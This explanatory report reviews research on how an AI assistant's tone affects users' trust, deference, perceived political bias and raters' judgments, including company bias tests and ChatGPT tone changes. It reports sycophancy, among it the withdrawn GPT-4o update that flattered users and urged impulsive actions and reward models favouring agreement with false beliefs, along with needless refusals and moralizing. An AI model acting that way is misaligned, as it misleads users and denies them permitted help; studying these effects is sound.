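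Participants' comments help explain why copying their speech didn't increase reliance. Some enjoyed it, including one who liked being called "diva". Others thought the assistant was mocking them or found the slang exaggerated. One objected to an AI using African American English, especially if the programmer wasn't Black. An assistant can therefore offend by matching a user's vocabulary if the user sees this as imitation, even though the same words from a friend might not offend.

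*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) comes closest to testing agreement in the wrong tone, because it varied both whether the AI agreed with people and how it behaved. The researchers first measured the opinions and extroversion of 1,000 people in Britain. Each person then spent three to five minutes discussing one of five issues, such as higher taxes for the rich, with a version of GPT-5. The researchers instructed the model to argue for or against the proposal and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert.

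People trusted the assistant more when it shared their opinion, but not when it shared their personality. Introverts trusted the introverted assistant less than extroverts did. Eder and colleagues think introverts may have struggled to keep a conversation going with a reserved partner. As with dialect, users didn't prefer the tone most like their own.

People also rated an assistant as warmer when it shared their opinion, whichever side it took. The conversations were live, so the assistant may actually have written more warmly to people it agreed with. Or people could be forgiving coldness in an assistant that agrees with them, or not noticing it. The main analysis estimates the effects of opinion and personality separately, so it can't show whether personality matters less when the assistant agrees. The researchers could test this with the data they already have.

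None of these experiments matched an assistant's political vocabulary to the user's, but *Personalized to Persuade*, by Yazan and colleagues, cites a related experiment on matching reasons. In two of its three tasks, people agreed with AI advice more often when the explanations were based on their own decision criteria. Those explanations differed in content as well as wording, so they are closer to moral reframing than to a change of tone.

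### Does a disliked tone reduce deference?

Three of the experiments measured reactions to the tone, trust in the assistant and deference to it. The table compares them.

| Tones compared | Reaction to the tone | Trust | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and neutral, Yazan and colleagues | Warmth 5.4 and 4.5 out of 7 | Honesty and integrity 4.8 and 4.9 out of 7 | 57% of those who had approved the budget switched in both groups |
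| Extroverted and introverted, Eder and colleagues | Warmth 3.4 and 3.0 out of 5 | 3.4 out of 5 for both | Opinions moved 0.20 points towards the assistant's side in both groups |
| Standard and African American English, Basoah and colleagues | Standard English more satisfying by 0.20 standard deviations | Higher for standard English by 0.19 | Higher for standard English by 0.12 |
| Standard English and queer slang, Basoah and colleagues | Standard English less frustrating by 0.25 standard deviations | No significant difference | No significant difference |

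A tone people dislike seems to reduce their liking for an AI more than their deference to it, and the drop in deference is often too small to detect. This fits the earlier finding by Landes and colleagues that people kept following a chatbot's advice after its useless answers had destroyed their trust in it. But the speakers of African American English relied a little less on the assistant they liked less, and the humorous arguments moved people away from the AI's position.

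In both exceptions, the tone may have made the AI seem less competent. Okoso and colleagues think the jokes made the AI's arguments seem less serious, and a few participants in Basoah and colleagues' study associated the dialect with "improper English". Su's results suggest that people follow advice mainly when they think the adviser is competent. A merely irritating tone might therefore have little effect on whether people follow the AI's advice, while a tone that makes the AI seem careless or ignorant might have more. Nobody has tested this directly, but researchers could do so by giving the same advice in two tones that people dislike equally, only one of which makes the adviser seem incompetent.

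Most of the tones were also fairly mild. In both experiments by Yazan and colleagues, people rated even the neutral chatbot above the midpoint for warmth. None of the experiments used a lecture, a sneer or cheerful advice to someone in mourning, so their small effects are weak evidence about the tones people complain about most.

The experiments were also short, and many used prewritten answers that couldn't respond to a user's annoyance. Paid participants had a reason to stay until the end, whereas an ordinary user can close the window. Eder and colleagues' data give a small hint that tone affects how long people keep talking: conversations averaged 6.3 turns with the extroverted assistant and 5.7 with the introverted one. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice but finds it tiresome might not ask it anything the next day, and a single-session experiment would count that person as fully deferential.

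## User ratings, company tests and complaints about tone

Users who find a chatbot tiresome can rate its answers badly, complain in public or stop using it, and companies adjust their models partly in response. How chatbots sound therefore depends partly on what users and companies consider a fair answer. Researchers have surveyed thousands of people about chatbots' political answers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have built their own tests. Most of this work is about political slant, which people can see in an answer's tone as well as its position.

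### How Americans rate political slant

Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions. Americans then compared the answers in pairs without knowing which model wrote each one. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgments by 10,007 people.

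*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker one in seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived lean, four times that of Google's. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reports that people saw no slant in one of Google's models on 21 of the 30 topics.

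One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. An Alibaba model favoured abolition, which it wrote "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". People rated this answer left-leaning. A Google model gave strong arguments from both sides and concluded there was no consensus, and people rated that answer neutral.

Only the first answer takes a side. It appeals to fairness and the value of life and doesn't mention victims' families. The second answer is much more cautious. The raters could have been reacting to the difference in position, moral register or tone.

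The researchers also told models to be neutral. People, especially Republicans, then saw less slant. People also rated the answers as better, trusted them more and were more willing to consider using the model. The neutral answers used more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex", but they also covered both sides, so the improvement can't be attributed to wording alone. A cleaner test would still argue for abolishing the death penalty but change the reasons, for example by arguing that conservatives shouldn't trust the state with the power to kill. If people rated that version as less left-leaning, moral register would be part of what they mean by slant.

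Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* (2025), which covers a later round of the study, reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers highest for quality, even above answers slanted towards their own side. The result may be partly circular, since someone who likes an answer may be more willing to call it unslanted. But it suggests that people don't simply reward a chatbot for agreeing with them.

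Perceived slant can also affect how much people defer to a model. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers warned Republicans that chatbots might lean left and warned Democrats that chatbots might lean right. As the title states, perceived bias makes models less persuasive. An unfamiliar tone could have a similar effect if it makes an answer people agree with look slanted, though the experiment did not vary tone.

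### Approval from people on both sides

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, come closer to separating agreement from the other things people like in an answer. They adapted 200 questions on 20 American controversies from Reddit posts and had five models answer each one in about 150 words. GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for each side and a balanced answer with one short paragraph per side. Then 7,434 people each gave their position on four issues and rated one answer per issue, without knowing which model had written it.

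The table shows average agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response". A score of 0 means "strongly disagree", 0.75 means "agree" and 1 means "strongly agree".

| Answer | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argument for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argument for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced answer | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no special instructions | 0.64 | 0.70 |
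| Gemini 3 Flash, no special instructions | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, no special instructions | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, no special instructions | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, no special instructions | 0.59 | 0.70 |

People gave an argument for their own side only slightly higher approval than a balanced answer, and they rated the two almost equally fair. There were exceptions, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin".

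Stray and colleagues propose a definition of neutrality based on these ratings. They first discard any answer if another gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other. The neutral answer is the remaining one that the two sides approve of most equally. The balanced answer met this definition on 60% of the issues, and no other type of answer did so on more than 15%. Under this definition, users decide what is neutral, which makes it close to perceived legitimacy. Tone also matters, because an answer that covers both sides evenly but in a tone contemptuous of one would lose that side's approval.

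The participants explained each rating in their own words, and a model sorted the explanations by reason. When participants liked an answer, they praised its respectful, calm tone in 75% to 88% of explanations, depending on the type of answer. They mentioned only clarity about as often. When they disliked an answer, they complained about an inappropriate tone in 13% to 19% of explanations, which included complaints about preachy, flippant, condescending and relentlessly cheerful language. They complained far more often that the answer was one-sided (45% to 60%). In another 6% or 7%, they objected to cost-benefit reasoning about a moral question, which is a complaint about moral register.

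People disliked only 8% of the answers overall, so between 1% and 2% of ratings combined strong dislike with a complaint about tone. Tone probably bothered people more often than that, because the researchers sorted explanations only for answers with very high or very low scores, and more than half of the answers fell in between. Someone who agrees with an answer but finds it preachy might well give it a middling score.

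Many participants read an argument for their own side. Researchers could answer the question more directly by counting how many of those who gave it a low or middling score blamed the tone. Stray and colleagues have published the ratings and explanations, but their paper doesn't report this count. The count would also cover only a narrow range of tones, because all the arguments came from one model that was instructed to state its points as facts.

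Raters gave lower approval to answers to politically or emotionally charged questions than to answers to neutral ones. This is relevant to tone, but the raters were reading somebody else's question. A parent who is angry about vouchers and gets a measured reply might react quite differently from a stranger who reads the exchange.

### OpenAI's test

Companies can't survey thousands of people every time they change a model, so they use other models as judges. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five range from a charged liberal question to a charged conservative one. On immigration, the charged liberal question is why the country funds "racist border militarization" while children die seeking asylum. The charged conservative question is why the military isn't defending the border when "our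 country is being invaded."

GPT-5 scored the answers for five kinds of bias, which OpenAI calls axes:

- **User invalidation:** dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- **User escalation:** repeating and amplifying the political stance in the question.
- **Personal political expression:** presenting political opinions as the model's own.
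- **Asymmetric coverage:** emphasising one side when the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer.
- **Political refusal:** declining to discuss a political question without a good reason.

User invalidation and user escalation are about how an answer treats the person asking, and either can occur with liberal or conservative users. Suppose the man who asked about the border gets an answer that supports sending troops but puts "invaded" in scare quotes. This is a clear example of agreement in the wrong manner, because the scare quotes imply he is a crank. Escalation is closer to the opposite problem, because the answer matches the user's anger too closely. It also involves more than manner, since an answer that amplifies a user's stance takes the user's side.

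OpenAI writes that a model "may mirror the user's tone" as long as its reasoning, coverage and facts stay neutral. This standard could be hard to apply. If a furious user gets a reply that opens with "This is outrageous", a judge has to decide whether it is sympathising with the user or escalating the argument.

On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, o3 and GPT-4o had the worst scores among the older models, at 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Bias was rare on neutral and slightly slanted questions and moderate on charged ones. Charged liberal questions affected the models more than charged conservative ones. Biased answers usually contained a personal opinion, one-sided coverage or escalation, while invalidation was rare.

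By this measure, models were more likely to amplify a user's politics than to dismiss them. That is consistent with complaints about preachiness, because a model can lecture users without dismissing their politics, and such a lecture might pass the test.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations aren't political, so this figure understates how often bias appears in political responses. Zu found that 3.9% of conversations were political. If the same share of responses is political, fewer than about one in 400 political responses would show signs of bias.

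The main weakness of the company tests is who does the grading. Grimmer told Fox Business that models could make their answers more neutral when asked, but couldn't assess bias the way his respondents did. Hall argues that companies shouldn't grade themselves, partly because the public is unlikely to trust the results. OpenAI's published scores also stop at GPT-5, so they don't cover GPT-5.4, which had the largest gap in approval between liberals and conservatives among the five newer models that Stray and colleagues tested.

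### Anthropic's test

Anthropic tests whether a model treats opposing political sides equally. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the company gives the model pairs of prompts, one from each side, and compares the two answers. For example, a pair might be a request for an essay in favour of stricter gun laws and a request for one against them. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says that a model would score poorly if it defended one position at length and gave the other a single sentence.

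eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* lists the scores from November 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%. Anthropic's models have since improved slightly. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96% in April 2026, and The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports 99% for the Claude 5.5 models that October. The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, also tried 36 pairs of its own on two of these models. A judge from another company rated 34 to 36 of the pairs as even-handed.

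A high score doesn't mean that users will like the tone. If a model began both essays on gun laws with the same lecture about respectful debate, it would treat the two users equally but give both a reason to be annoyed. OpenAI's test has a category that covers at least some disrespect towards users, whereas Anthropic's mainly detects disrespect shown more to one side than the other.

Anthropic also measures how often a model's answers acknowledge opposing views. Among the scores eWeek lists, the rate ranged from 28% for Sonnet 4.5 to 46% for Opus 4.1. Acknowledging opposing views is probably good in an explanation of gun laws, but a campaigner who asked for a speech might see a paragraph about the other side's concerns as reluctance to help, even though the model wrote the speech.

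Judges also disagree about what even-handedness requires. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Claude's ratings with GPT-5's on 250 prompts. The two judges differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, so it may have given credit for a polite tone even when a user would find the answer useless.

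Scores for equal treatment also don't predict what people perceive. Grok 4 did better than most models on Anthropic's test, but people in Hall's later round of ratings judged Grok the most left-leaning of the major models. Both findings can be true because a model can help both sides equally and still lean one way when someone asks what it thinks.

However, people rarely ask directly for political guidance. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics or social issues, but only about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. Most people probably form their impressions of a chatbot's fairness from its answers to more ordinary questions.

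### Complaints about ChatGPT

OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's tone several times after users complained. In April 2025, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had also done well in trials with users, so people can approve of individual answers and still come to dislike the model.

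In August 2025, users made the opposite complaint. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users found the new model cold and curt. Some compared losing GPT-4o to losing a friend. OpenAI soon made GPT-4o available again to paying customers and adjusted GPT-5 to be warmer. The protest was not only about tone, because users were also angry that OpenAI had given no warning before removing a model they relied on.

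By early 2026, the complaint was that ChatGPT was preachy and presumptuous. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) announced a model with fewer needless refusals, fewer "moralizing preambles" and less of the tone that OpenAI called "cringe". The company promised to cut phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath."

One of OpenAI's examples comes close to agreement in the wrong tone. A user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. The older model, GPT-5.2 Instant, first assures the user that they are "not broken", then blames the city's dating culture. GPT-5.3 Instant also blames the city, but opens by observing that a lot of people there struggle with dating. The main improvement is that the new answer doesn't start by treating the user as someone in distress, though it still reassures them later that their situation is not a personal failure.

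In another example, the change goes beyond tone. A user asks for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot. GPT-5.2 Instant refuses to help with hitting a real target and gives a long list of safer alternatives, while GPT-5.3 Instant starts the calculation. The user might call the first answer preachy, but its preamble explained a refusal. OpenAI also reported that the new model made fewer factual errors, including 26.8% fewer on high-stakes topics when it could search the web. If users became happier with ChatGPT after the update, several changes could explain it.

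SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes ChatGPT feel less 'cringe' with GPT-5.3 Instant update* (2026) reports that some people on social media welcomed the directness, while others still missed the intimacy of GPT-4o.

These complaints come from self-selected users, who may be unusually attached to a model or annoyed by it. They show that tone matters a great deal to some people, but not how many. Users also seldom say whether they agreed with the answer. A company could find out both by asking a random sample of users, after a conversation, whether they agreed with what the chatbot told them and, separately, whether they liked how it addressed them.

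OpenAI has also responded by letting users choose the tone. Its *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) states that ChatGPT should be "not preachy or closed off" by default and that users can adjust its tone without changing the facts. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments give some reason to doubt the second claim, since asking models to be warm made them somewhat less accurate.

The same statement advises users who get a response that "feels off" to check the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, to see whether the behaviour is intentional. The Model Spec may now be less useful for questions of tone. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI organised the document around five values, including honesty and care, and retired much of the detailed guidance on style because, it reasoned, more capable models need judgment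 in situations that instructions don't cover. A user who finds an answer condescending can still argue that it wasn't caring, but will have fewer specific rules to cite.

### Respect and the acceptance of decisions

Research on procedural justice offers one reason why manner might affect perceived legitimacy. Its central finding is that people accept decisions more readily, even unfavourable ones, when they think the process was fair. The psychologist Tom Tyler, who interviewed Chicago residents about the police and courts for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), emphasises four parts of a fair process: people can give their side, the authority is neutral, it treats them with respect, and its motives seem good.

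Interviews can't show that respect causes acceptance, because people who already trust the police may remember an officer as more polite. *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy* (Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial of the idea in Australia. Officers at some roadside breath tests followed a script designed to be fair and respectful, while others carried out the tests as usual. Drivers who heard the script viewed the police more favourably, although everyone took the same breath test. A similar trial in Scotland did not repeat the result, and drivers there were less satisfied with officers who had used the new approach. Scripted respect evidently doesn't always work, so companies that write polite phrases into a chatbot's instructions may not get the response they want.

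Bankins, Formosa and colleagues (2022) applied these ideas to AI in *AI Decision Making with Dignity?* They asked people to imagine receiving workplace decisions, and varied whether a human or an AI made the decision and whether it was favourable. People generally felt more respected by human decision-makers than by AI, and more respected when the decision went their way. On some measures, they preferred a favourable decision from an AI to an unfavourable one from a human.

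So people can feel they were treated more respectfully because they liked the outcome. Eder and colleagues similarly found that people rated an assistant as warmer when it shared their opinion.

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) described automated decisions, such as refusing a loan, and kept each decision the same while varying how the system explained it. The style of explanation affected people's judgments of justice mainly when they saw several styles and could compare them. The explanations differed in the kind of information they gave, not in politeness, so this isn't a direct test of respect either.

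Both experiments concern decisions that people have to live with, whereas most chatbots only give advice. A person who already agrees with the advice has no decision to accept, so respect makes less difference. Respect may also matter less from a chatbot because, in Tyler's account, people value it partly as a sign of their standing in a community. A private company's chatbot can't confer much standing, but a benefits office's chatbot might, because a claimant could take its condescension as the government's opinion of her, even if her claim is approved.

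## Whether tone helps or misleads the people who check models

Users, paid raters and companies' own testers all check what models write, and tone could affect how well they do it. For example, some of the model-written letters that the benefits clerk reviews might give the wrong payment date. A cold or preachy draft might make her suspicious enough to read closely and find the mistake, or annoy her so much that she rejects a letter with the right date. If a draft sounds just like one of her own, she might approve it without reading to the end.

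Studies rarely plant errors in an answer and count how many of them people catch. Most measure what people think of an answer, which shows only indirectly how carefully they would check it.

### Does the right tone stop people checking?

*The Decision to Verify*, the experiment with trivia questions, is the closest thing to a direct test. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, and people accepted more of the wrong ones when they came with praise and emojis. In the separate experiment on flood barriers, which had no right answer, Yazan and colleagues found that warmth made no detectable difference to decisions. But people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly thought the assistant less competent and still relied on it more, so being sceptical of AI evidently doesn't guarantee that someone will check it.

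Agreement has a clearer effect than tone. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 804 people imagined that they were the person at the centre of a conflict from r/AmITheAsshole. Reddit users had judged that person to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had disagreed. Participants read a machine-like or friendly reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, GPT-4o rewrote the machine-like replies in the tone of a close friend to make the friendly ones, keeping the content the same.

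People whose side the AI took judged themselves about two points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 1.45 points less willing to apologise or make amends. The friendly tone had no detectable effect on either measure. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Agreement had smaller effects there, 1.04 and 0.49 points, but in the same direction.

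People also preferred the AI that agreed with them. In the experiment with imagined conflicts, they rated the quality of its replies 0.64 points higher and their willingness to use it again 0.83 points higher. They trusted it more too. Many participants called the AI "objective" or "fair", about as often when it simply took their side as when it didn't.

These differences may overstate the appeal of agreement, because the experiments had no neutral condition. In the live conversations, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some people may have disliked the second chatbot for being harsh rather than for disagreeing. Cheng and colleagues note that people often took neutral replies as approval, so a neutral condition would be hard to create.

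Tone did affect whether people saw the AI as honest and well-meaning. Agreement seems to have raised this kind of trust by about 0.6 points when the reply sounded machine-like, but hardly at all when it sounded friendly.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, found a similar pattern when 224 Americans talked with GPT-4o about self-driving cars. The chatbot either adopted the user's opinion or kept giving both sides, and its tone was either neutral or full of praise. Agreement made the neutral chatbot seem more authentic (4.09 out of 7, compared with 3.71 when it gave both sides) but made the complimentary one seem less authentic (3.55 compared with 4.03). People trusted the chatbot more when it seemed authentic. But each group had only about 56 people, and they rated the complimentary chatbot as only slightly more complimentary (4.97 compared with 4.81), so many may not have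 noticed much difference in tone.

Praise may therefore make people suspicious of an AI that agrees with them, while a sober tone makes its agreement look like an independent judgment. This doesn't necessarily contradict the trivia experiment. Those participants had no opinion for the chatbot to flatter, so its praise gave them less reason to doubt the answer. When someone asks about a quarrel or a political issue, a neutral tone might be more likely than a warm one to stop them checking.

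### Do people reject good answers because of their style?

Websites that compare models show users two anonymous answers to their question and ask them to vote for the better one. These votes provide a lot of data on style. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, a site run by the French government. They estimated how style affected the odds of winning after accounting for which models wrote the answers.

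The table shows the change in the odds of winning for an answer that had one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival, with the other measured features held equal. It also shows the resulting chance of winning for an answer that would otherwise have had a 50% chance.

| Feature | Change in the odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| More varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 54% |
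| More bold text | +11.0% | 53% |
| Greater length | +8.3% | 52% |
| More emojis | +3.3% | 51% |

A simpler analysis of formatting alone linked bold text to 22% higher odds overall and 64% higher odds on questions about politics and government, although the differences between topics are uncertain. Bold text mattered much less after several rounds of conversation. People who keep talking to a model may judge it more on substance, but they also choose when to continue, so other differences could explain this.

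We can't tell from the votes whether style misled people, since a better answer may also be better organised. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the model ranking to account for formatting, the new ranking matched independent tests of ability no better than the original. This is a reason not to treat every stylistic preference as a mistake.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) came closer to holding content equal. A model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. One flattering version of an answer about exercise praised the user's "insightful question". For each feature, people compared 100 pairs of answers, with three people judging each pair.

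People chose the flattering version only about half the time, while models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. So the people had no general preference for flattery, unlike the participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, who preferred an AI that took their side. One likely reason is that these raters were reading answers to someone else's question, and it is easier to see through praise when it is meant for a stranger.

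Confident wording can also mislead raters about accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write answers at different levels of assertiveness, and found that people tended to overlook factual errors in the more assertive ones. A careful answer that admits uncertainty may therefore be rated below a confident one that is wrong.

Raters also differ in their tastes. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) developed a method to find which features people reward in different collections of ratings. They report that Reddit users liked informality and jokes, while the raters behind two other collections disliked them. A joke that helps an answer with one group may hurt it with another, whether or not the answer is sound.

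### Does a wrong tone make people look closer?

The main evidence for this is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), expert testers talked with the new model before its release in what the company calls "vibe checks". None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, but some were concerned about changes in tone and style, and some thought the model "felt" slightly off.

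Testers were uneasy about the tone of an OpenAI model, but the company released it because its automated tests and trial with users looked good. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. Besides flattering users, the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The testers' unease about tone had been a sign of this more serious problem. OpenAI then committed to blocking releases on the basis of such judgments from testers, even when other measures look good.

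We know about this warning because it turned out to be right. We don't know how often testers feel uneasy about a model that has nothing wrong with it. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, observes that weird models are common during development and that it can be very hard to tell what is off about them. Even after noticing the odd tone, the testers didn't know what to look for, and the release went ahead.

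The best supported of the three possibilities is that people are less careful with answers that suit them, though most of the evidence is about agreement, and the results on warmth are mixed. The evidence that people reject good answers because of their style is weaker and comes mostly from small differences in preference between two answers. The evidence that a wrong tone leads to better checking is mainly OpenAI's account of a single case, in which testers' concern about tone was a useful warning that the company didn't act on.

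### How ratings become part of a model

A rater's taste matters more when companies use the ratings for training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, the company scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. People can't score every answer, so companies usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed how this process can turn a bias in ratings into a larger bias in the model. They use a standard formula in which each answer has a score, *r*, and the scores reflect how often people prefer one answer to another:

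Probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>))

In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's score and *β* is how strongly the developer trains the model towards high scores. It then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

The paper is about agreement with users' false beliefs, but its mathematics applies to any feature of an answer, including tone. Suppose raters choose the warmer of two otherwise identical answers 55% of the time.

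1. The difference in score between the two answers is the logarithm of 0.55/0.45, or about 0.2.
2. Before training, the model gives the warm answer half the time.
3. After training, it gives the warm answer 55% of the time if *β* is 1, 73% if *β* is 5 and 88% if *β* is 10.

A slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model. Real training only approximates this, and it can't amplify a tone the model never used.

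Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On about 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that agreed had a higher average score. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on the questions where the scores favoured it and less common on the rest.

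Reward models can also exaggerate people's preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from several reward models' training data. When only one of two answers contained a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. In the tests with rewritten answers, reward models scored the answer with a list higher 89.5% of the time. Across all five features, the models' choices were positively correlated with the exaggerated style (0.36), while people's choices were slightly negatively correlated with it (−0.12).

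*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) presents a large collection of human ratings in which raters of the English answers tended to prefer longer ones. Reinforcement learning based on those ratings made a model's answers much longer than the ones the reward model was trained on.

This kind of training gives everyone the tone that the raters liked. A user with different tastes may then find the model irritating on every subject, no matter how often they agree with it.

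It also matters whether people are rating answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues suspect that such ratings encourage sycophancy more than ratings by independent people do, because a user who holds a false belief is likely to reward an answer that shares it. They haven't tested this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the people who asked the questions, and OpenAI thinks its new use of them contributed to the trouble with GPT-4o. Leaving these ratings out would also lose information about tone, since only the grieving user knows whether an answer's cheerfulness hurt, even if a stranger can judge whether the answer is correct.

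Developers can partly correct for such biases. Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief by just enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave reward models extra examples in which the exaggerated version loses. This reduced how often the models disagreed with people, but only from 39.4% to 32.5% of cases.

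### Is a wrong tone evidence of wrong values?

People who agree with a model but dislike its tone might wonder whether its values differ from theirs. "Values" here means the pattern of the model's verdicts across many cases, including ones they haven't asked about. A tone they dislike is weaker evidence of different values if it is also common in models that share their values.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have values that diverge from the user's. Before the user has seen any answers, there is a 10% chance that a given model is one of them. The table compares two situations, using invented rates throughout.

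| | Off tone is common in all models | Off tone is rare unless values diverge |
|---|---|---|
| Models with diverging values that sound off | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Other models that sound off | 450 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Chance that a model that sounds off has diverging values | 60 of 510, or about 12% | 60 of 150, or 40% |

In the first situation, an off tone raises the estimate from 10% to only about 12%, so the user learns almost nothing. In the second, it raises the estimate to 40%, which would justify checking the model more carefully. A tone that sounds right isn't very reassuring in either situation, since it lowers the estimate only to about 8% in the first and 5% in the second.

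Nobody has measured the real rates, but the first situation seems more realistic for cheerfulness, coldness and other general features of tone. These features depend heavily on raters' tastes and can change while the model's verdicts stay mostly the same. Li and colleagues note that politeness and empathy don't necessarily reflect a model's underlying position.

Tone becomes worse evidence once a company trains it directly. Suppose users complain, and the company adjusts its models until only 5% of those with diverging values and 5% of the rest sound off. A model that sounds off then has a 5 in 50, or 10%, chance of having diverging values, the same as at the start. Users would like the tone better, but it would no longer tell them anything about the model's values.

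There is a stronger case for taking discomfort seriously when the discomfort concerns moral register, because moral register includes the reasons for a verdict. Suppose a man has lost a ring his grandmother gave him, and he asks a chatbot whether to tell her. He believes he owes her the truth. The chatbot advises him to tell her because she will probably notice and be more upset later. He agrees with the advice but finds the reasoning cold.

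His discomfort may reflect a real difference between his reason and the chatbot's. If he could buy an identical ring without her ever finding out, he would still think he should tell her, but the chatbot's reason would no longer apply. People who agree with an AI adviser now but expect to disagree with it later may be thinking of a difference like this. Kirgis's comparison of models from different companies gives this view some support, since differences in the models' reasons roughly matched differences in their verdicts.

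But the reasons a model gives don't always predict its later verdicts. Because of moral mimicry, a model could give the man and his sister different reasons but the same advice in every case. A model could also talk about honesty in terms the man likes, but advise him to hide the loss once he has a replacement.

He can learn more by changing the case than by thinking about the tone. He could ask about the identical ring and see whether the advice changes. He could also describe the situation as a stranger's, as Li and colleagues did in their experiments, to see whether the chatbot softened its verdict for him.
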